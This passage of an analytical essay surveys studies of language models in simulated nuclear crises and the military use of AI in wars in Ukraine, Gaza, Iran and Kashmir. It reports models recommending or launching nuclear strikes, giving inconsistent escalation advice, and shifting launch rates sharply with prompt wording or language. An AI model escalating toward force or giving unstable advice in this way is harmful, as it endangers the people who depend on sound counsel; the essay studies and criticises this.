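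Language models learn from existing text, which includes Cold War strategy and fiction about nuclear war. Payne's two leaders also resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, so the models may have been continuing a familiar story. He replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same characters. The story alone would not explain those differences, but it could still explain what the models had in common, such as never making a concession.

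The models also risked no harm to themselves. Payne suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back partly out of fear, and that models may use smaller nuclear weapons readily because they lack that fear. None of these studies describes a government that lets a model decide whether to use force, and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The rates of nuclear use in these games are therefore poor estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

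### Whether the advice is consistent

If models only advise, it matters more whether they give the same advice in the same situation. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five answers to a prompt about escalation agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. This happened for 13% of the prompts with Gemini and 42% with DeepSeek.

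Human experts disagree too, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect experts' answers for comparison. But an official can more easily keep asking a model than a human adviser, who would notice the repetition. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. A leader shown only that answer would not know that the model usually did not recommend a threat. Officials could avoid this by asking many times and reporting how often the model gave each answer.

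Consistent advice can still be dangerous. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Advice that is consistent in tests may also change in a real crisis. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, based on its earlier behaviour, but this proved wrong as the deadline approached. Officials could make the same mistake about their own software if it had given cautious advice in years of peacetime exercises. They would need to test it with deadlines, false reports and the prospect of defeat before relying on it.

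### Steering models towards restraint

Elbaum and Panter found that simple changes could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the version of Rivera and colleagues' game that starts without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each setup ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 8% lower |
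| Asked the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.6 |
| Reduced the randomness of its answers almost to zero | 3.3 |
| Asked the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.8 |

The last of these changes also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because they tested one small model in one game and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Reducing randomness also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which would lead to more attacks if that answer were to attack.

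Touchent found that changing the prompt's language can make a model more restrained. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. In its Japanese reasoning, it often raised moral costs and the loss of millions of lives, which were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so this works only on some models.

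Restraint could also be a disadvantage if rivals knew about it. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took territory from it. His rules exaggerate the reward for aggression, but a government might have trouble deterring rivals if they knew it relied on a model that always advised backing down. It would need a model that advised restraint in a confused or accidental clash but still treated a deliberate attack as a serious threat, and none of these studies has tested whether a model can reliably distinguish the two.

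Small changes in wording can also unintentionally make a model more aggressive. In a separate test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, the language of the prompt. That instruction alone raised the model's launch rate from 40% to 93%.

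## AI in the wars of the 2020s

Armed forces have now used AI in several wars, which provide evidence about its performance in combat that simulated crises can't. These wars are only indirect evidence about the long peace, because no two great powers have fought each other with advanced AI. But they offer a rough test of three common claims: that AI makes war cheap, that it favours the attacker, and that it leads governments to expect a quick victory.

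### What armed forces have used AI for

Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. She sorts its military uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons and cyber operations. In recent wars, armed forces have talked mostly about intelligence analysis, particularly software that looks for targets.

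Most drones in the Ukraine war had human pilots, at least in 2024. Scharre, who visited that year, reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that these drones depended completely on a communications link to their operators. AI can help when jamming breaks that link. Russia's Lancet, a drone that dives into its target and explodes, carries small Nvidia computers that recognise the target during the final approach, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a study of smaller wars by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026). A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Neither side had fielded fully autonomous swarms by August 2026.

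The Israeli army has confirmed that in Gaza it used Gospel, software that recommends targets such as buildings. Some of its officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that a second system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that about 10% of these were mistakes and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and not a list of targets.

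The United States has used AI most heavily against Iran, which it and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, confirmed that AI tools screened incoming data for human analysts but would not name them (Manson 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). An air force general said AI had cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20–30 minutes to two or three seconds.

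Many of the more striking claims rest on unnamed sources. Such sources told the Washington Post that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude. The two systems proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official claimed the strikes on Iran also involved xAI's model Grok.

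Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* repeats a claim that about 20 people can now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. A very similar comparison appeared in a 2024 study of American army exercises, so the claim may not describe the war in Iran.

### Cheap weapons and expensive wars

Some weapons have become cheaper, but little of the saving comes from AI. A small attack drone in Ukraine costs roughly $500. A Shahed, the Iranian long-range drone that Russia now builds itself, costs perhaps $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor that can shoot one down costs about $4 million. The small drones are cheap because they use mass-produced motors and cameras, and most Shaheds have flown to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

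AI can still reduce the cost of each hit. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that software that guides a drone through its final approach could raise the drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $500, an army spends about $3,300 per hit at a 15% success rate. At 75%, it would spend about $930, even if the software added $200 to the price of each drone.

Armies tend to spend the money they save with cheap drones on more weapons. Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024. Drones also haven't kept large numbers of soldiers from being killed. Well over 100,000 Russian soldiers died in the first three years of the invasion.

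Gaza is better evidence that a strong attacker can keep its own losses low. Between October 2023 and the ceasefire of October 2025, more than 67,000 Palestinians died, according to Gaza's health ministry, while fewer than 500 Israeli soldiers died in the ground campaign. However, Israel had a similar advantage in its 2014 war in Gaza, before it used these AI systems. That war killed more than 2,000 Palestinians and 67 Israeli soldiers.

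The harm from the Iran war has come mainly from its length. By late November 2026, after almost nine months, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). President Trump and his vice-president have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections. Evidently, voters can punish a government for a war in which machines do much of the work, even if those voters worry less about casualties.

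Nothing in these wars suggests that great powers could fight each other without heavy losses. Iran could close a shipping lane, but China or Russia could also destroy American bases and cities. The bargaining range between great powers will stay wide as long as leaders take that damage into account. AI is more likely to narrow the range in disputes with weaker states, which can do less harm in return.

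### Attack and defence

James Fearon argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that better targeting should favour the defender, though he calls this a guess. An attacker has to cross ground to take territory, which exposes its troops. It can use AI to aim fire that keeps the defender from shooting, but Fearon sees no reason why AI would improve that fire more than the defender's fire at the advancing troops. Defenders might also get more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

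Bondar's figures show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a vehicle has to survive five drone attacks to reach the enemy's trenches. Its chance of getting through is 44% if each attack succeeds 15% of the time, but about 0.1% if each succeeds 75% of the time. The attacker's drones would improve too, but they would first have to find defenders who are underground or under cover.

The war in Ukraine broadly supports Fearon's argument. Kempkey and colleagues note that cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles there. But drones also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which ethnic Armenians had controlled. Azerbaijan adopted the new weapons early and faced an opponent with few good defences against them. Fearon concludes that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory before others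 adapt.

He worries particularly about Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. The United States could reduce this danger by hiding and dispersing its conventional missiles, as states do with their nuclear forces. China would still have to send its troops across at least 130 kilometres of water, where Taiwan could target them with its own drones and missiles.

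In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six RAND colleagues divided war into four competitions and asked how AI might change each one. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their findings. The last column of the table is an inference from those findings, because three of the competitions are not between attackers and defenders.

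| Competition | RAND's finding | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or quality | Many cheap machines can beat a few excellent ones | Whichever side can build more |
| Hiding or finding | AI could coordinate decoys and false signals that overwhelm the other side's sensors | A hidden defender, or an attacker preparing a surprise |
| Centralised or decentralised command | Leaders will still set goals and let local units decide how to reach them, because each knows things the other doesn't | Neither side |
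| Cyber offence or cyber defence | AI could help programmers write code with fewer flaws | The defender, unless an attacker takes over its AI tools |

The finding about quantity uses Lanchester's square law, an equation from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. Suppose one air force has 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft. Its strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. An enemy with 950 simpler aircraft has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and would win with about 300 aircraft left.

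China's crewed J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Comparing the two forces this way assumes that all 950 can join the battle at once, which would be difficult if they had to share a few runways or fly a long way.

RAND's finding about deception is a problem for Fearon's argument. If hiding becomes easier than finding, an attacker could move while satellites are out of view, or send decoys ahead of the real force. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops surprised Russia by crossing into the Kursk region despite the drones watching the front. Ukraine later lost most of the territory it had taken. Surprise may therefore help attackers start an offensive more than it helps them keep the territory they take.

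The war in Iran is a poor test of Fearon's argument because the United States and Israel relied mainly on attacks from a distance and didn't have to move an army across the country. AI probably helped them find and hit targets more quickly. It could therefore make starting a bombing campaign more tempting, even if it also preserves one restraint on conquest by making a rival's territory harder to take.

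### Expectations of a quick victory

Wars often begin because the aggressor thinks it has found a way to win quickly, and a new technology is often part of the plan. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could encourage this thinking. AI can speed up both a war and attacks on command systems, so leaders might come to believe they can win by killing or isolating the enemy's leaders in the first few hours.

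| War | Why leaders expected to win quickly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Railways and modern industry would let the army defeat France and then turn on Russia | Germany lost after four years, and about 10 million people died |
| United States in Iraq, 2003 | Precise bombing would shock the enemy into collapse | Baghdad fell in three weeks, but American troops fought in Iraq until 2011 |
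| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | The invasion would go almost as easily as the seizure of Crimea in 2014 | Russia withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks, but the war went on for years |

Technology mattered more in some of these cases than in others. The invasion of Iraq fits the argument best, because the new weapons worked and the government fell quickly. American leaders misjudged the politics that followed. Russia's mistake in 2022 had less to do with technology, since President Putin seems to have expected little resistance from Ukrainians. Some historians doubt that German generals in 1914 expected a short war, because several privately feared a long one.

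The three wars are also examples of failure. The Brookings essay concedes that some wars end in quick victory, such as the Gulf War of 1991. A fair estimate of how often leaders are wrong about quick victory would have to include such victories and the wars that cautious leaders decided not to start.

Recent success can mislead leaders at least as much as new weapons can. The United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks in 1991, before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Russia took Crimea almost without fighting before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Before the United States attacked Iran in 2026, it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces used Claude in the Maduro operation, according to A News. If AI contributes to a series of small successes, leaders could become overconfident about a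 larger war even if nobody tells them that AI guarantees victory.

The attack on Iran closely resembled the scenario in the Brookings essay. On the first day it killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him and the war continued. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling officials that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the attacks with victory.

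The Washington Institute reports a more positive assessment from Cooper himself, who says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Both accounts could be right, because a country can lose many of its weapons and still refuse to stop fighting. It is less clear that AI affected the original decision to attack. The American defence secretary had announced an "AI-first" strategy a month earlier, but we can't infer from that what the president expected or why.

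*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* offers a reason why quick victories are likely to remain rare. Commercial AI does well when it has plenty of data and many chances to practise, in settings where most people follow the rules. Wars are rare and confusing, and each side changes its behaviour to defeat what the other has learned. Searching satellite images for launchers resembles the commercial tasks that AI does well, but predicting when a government will give in does not.

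Governments could learn opposite lessons from the war in Iran, and the experience will strengthen restraint only if leaders think it applies to them. Chinese leaders might conclude that even 13,000 strikes don't guarantee a quick victory and become more cautious about Taiwan. They might also decide that the Americans chose the wrong targets, or that Taiwan would give up sooner than Iran.

### Restraint between nuclear-armed states

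The United States attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but it has not attacked North Korea, which has them. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. This comparison can't prove that nuclear weapons made the difference, because North Korea also has thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. But we would expect the same pattern if AI had not weakened nuclear deterrence.

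NATO and Russia have also avoided war with each other over Ukraine. President Biden refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and in the first years of the war Russia didn't bomb the bases in Poland through which Western weapons reached Ukraine. When a missile killed two people in a Polish village in November 2022, allied governments waited for radar data and concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland and allied jets shot some down, but no further fighting followed.

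AI drew the United States further into the war without ending this restraint. American officers in Germany used Maven to help locate Russian equipment and passed the positions to Ukraine, according to American press reports. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and attacked airfields that housed long-range bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. The attack destroyed about ten aircraft by American estimates, and Ukraine's security service said the drones combined human control with AI. Russia responded with large conventional attacks on Ukraine.

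The raid shows that a smaller state can use cheap drones to attack a great power's nuclear forces. It didn't threaten Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed. Russian leaders knew almost immediately that Ukraine was responsible, because Ukraine claimed the attack. If a similar attack happened during a crisis with the United States and nobody claimed responsibility, they might suspect that a disarming strike had begun.

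India and Pakistan came closer to a full war. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next few days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and hundreds of drones, and both hit air bases. The fighting ended on 10 May after senior officers spoke by telephone. Trump said that American mediation had produced the ceasefire, but India denied this.

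An Indian general said later that year that the army had used AI software in the fighting to combine intelligence and identify targets. The more visible change was the number of drones, which let each side attack without risking pilots. This fits the surveys and war games in which people were less inclined to retaliate for the loss of a machine. But the drones did not keep the conflict small. The targets expanded from alleged militant camps to major air bases within four days. People on both sides still had time to stop, and AI that shortened that time would have weakened one of the few restraints that worked.

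### How a smaller war could spread

Kempkey and colleagues argue that researchers who study AI and war have paid too little attention to conflicts that don't begin between great powers. A civil war or a border dispute could draw in great powers on opposite sides. The study expresses the risk as

risk = R_war × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_war is the rate of smaller wars, R_inv is the share of those wars that draw in opposing great powers, R_esc is the share of those that create pressure for the great powers to fight each other directly, and R_de is the share in which someone defuses that pressure. The study labels the result a conditional probability, but it is the expected number of great-power wars over a period, because R_war is a rate.

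The study gives no values for these terms. Suppose, for illustration, that five smaller wars start each year, great powers back opposing sides in 10% of them, 20% of those wars create pressure for the great powers to fight each other directly, and governments fail to defuse that pressure 2% of the time. The risk of great-power war from this source is then 0.2% a year. If AI raised the three percentages to 15%, 30% and 4%, the risk would be 0.9% a year, or 4.5 times as high, because the increases multiply.

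A second formula covers the indirect effects of smaller wars. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and by a factor for the instability that smaller wars create. A factor of 1 means smaller wars have no effect, and a factor of 1.2 means they raise the risk by a fifth.

Kempkey and colleagues consider three ways smaller wars could lead to a great-power war. They think it somewhat likely that AI will increase the risk from proxy wars, in which outside powers support opposing sides, although the increase may be small. They expect smaller wars to damage relations between great powers more as fake images and recordings improve. They are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely.

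There is already considerable evidence of this spread. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russia's drones, North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build them, and Iran learns from how its designs perform in Ukraine. But if these countries learn mainly that drones make invasion harder, that could discourage war.

These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size. The study does not estimate the risk of great-power war, so it can't be used to work out what share of that risk comes from smaller wars. The judgements also depend on whether powerful AI spreads to smaller states and armed groups.

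The Cold War is the main evidence against the argument. By the study's count, none of its dozens of proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders were often managing serious danger, with hours to decide and long-established ways to communicate, and that AI could remove these advantages. The record is also too short to show that the danger was small. If there had been 50 such wars, each with a 5% risk of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been an 8% chance that none did.

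The record is less reassuring if China counts as a great power in 1950, because at least one smaller war, the one in Korea, became a great-power war. The study is less convincing in its claim that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. In their 1971 war, the Soviet Union supported India while the United States and China supported Pakistan.

Mistaken attacks could also turn a smaller war into a larger one. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. American officials have told reporters that US forces were involved, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Money.bg cites sources who blamed outdated coordinates. It isn't clear how much AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from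 unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed them up.

The next mistake could harm a great power's citizens. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because of outdated maps, and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised, but relations took several months to recover. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, a campaign against 13,000 targets will include about 13 mistakes. Faster targeting therefore raises the chance that a war will involve a great power by accident, unless the people checking the targets also become faster or more accurate.
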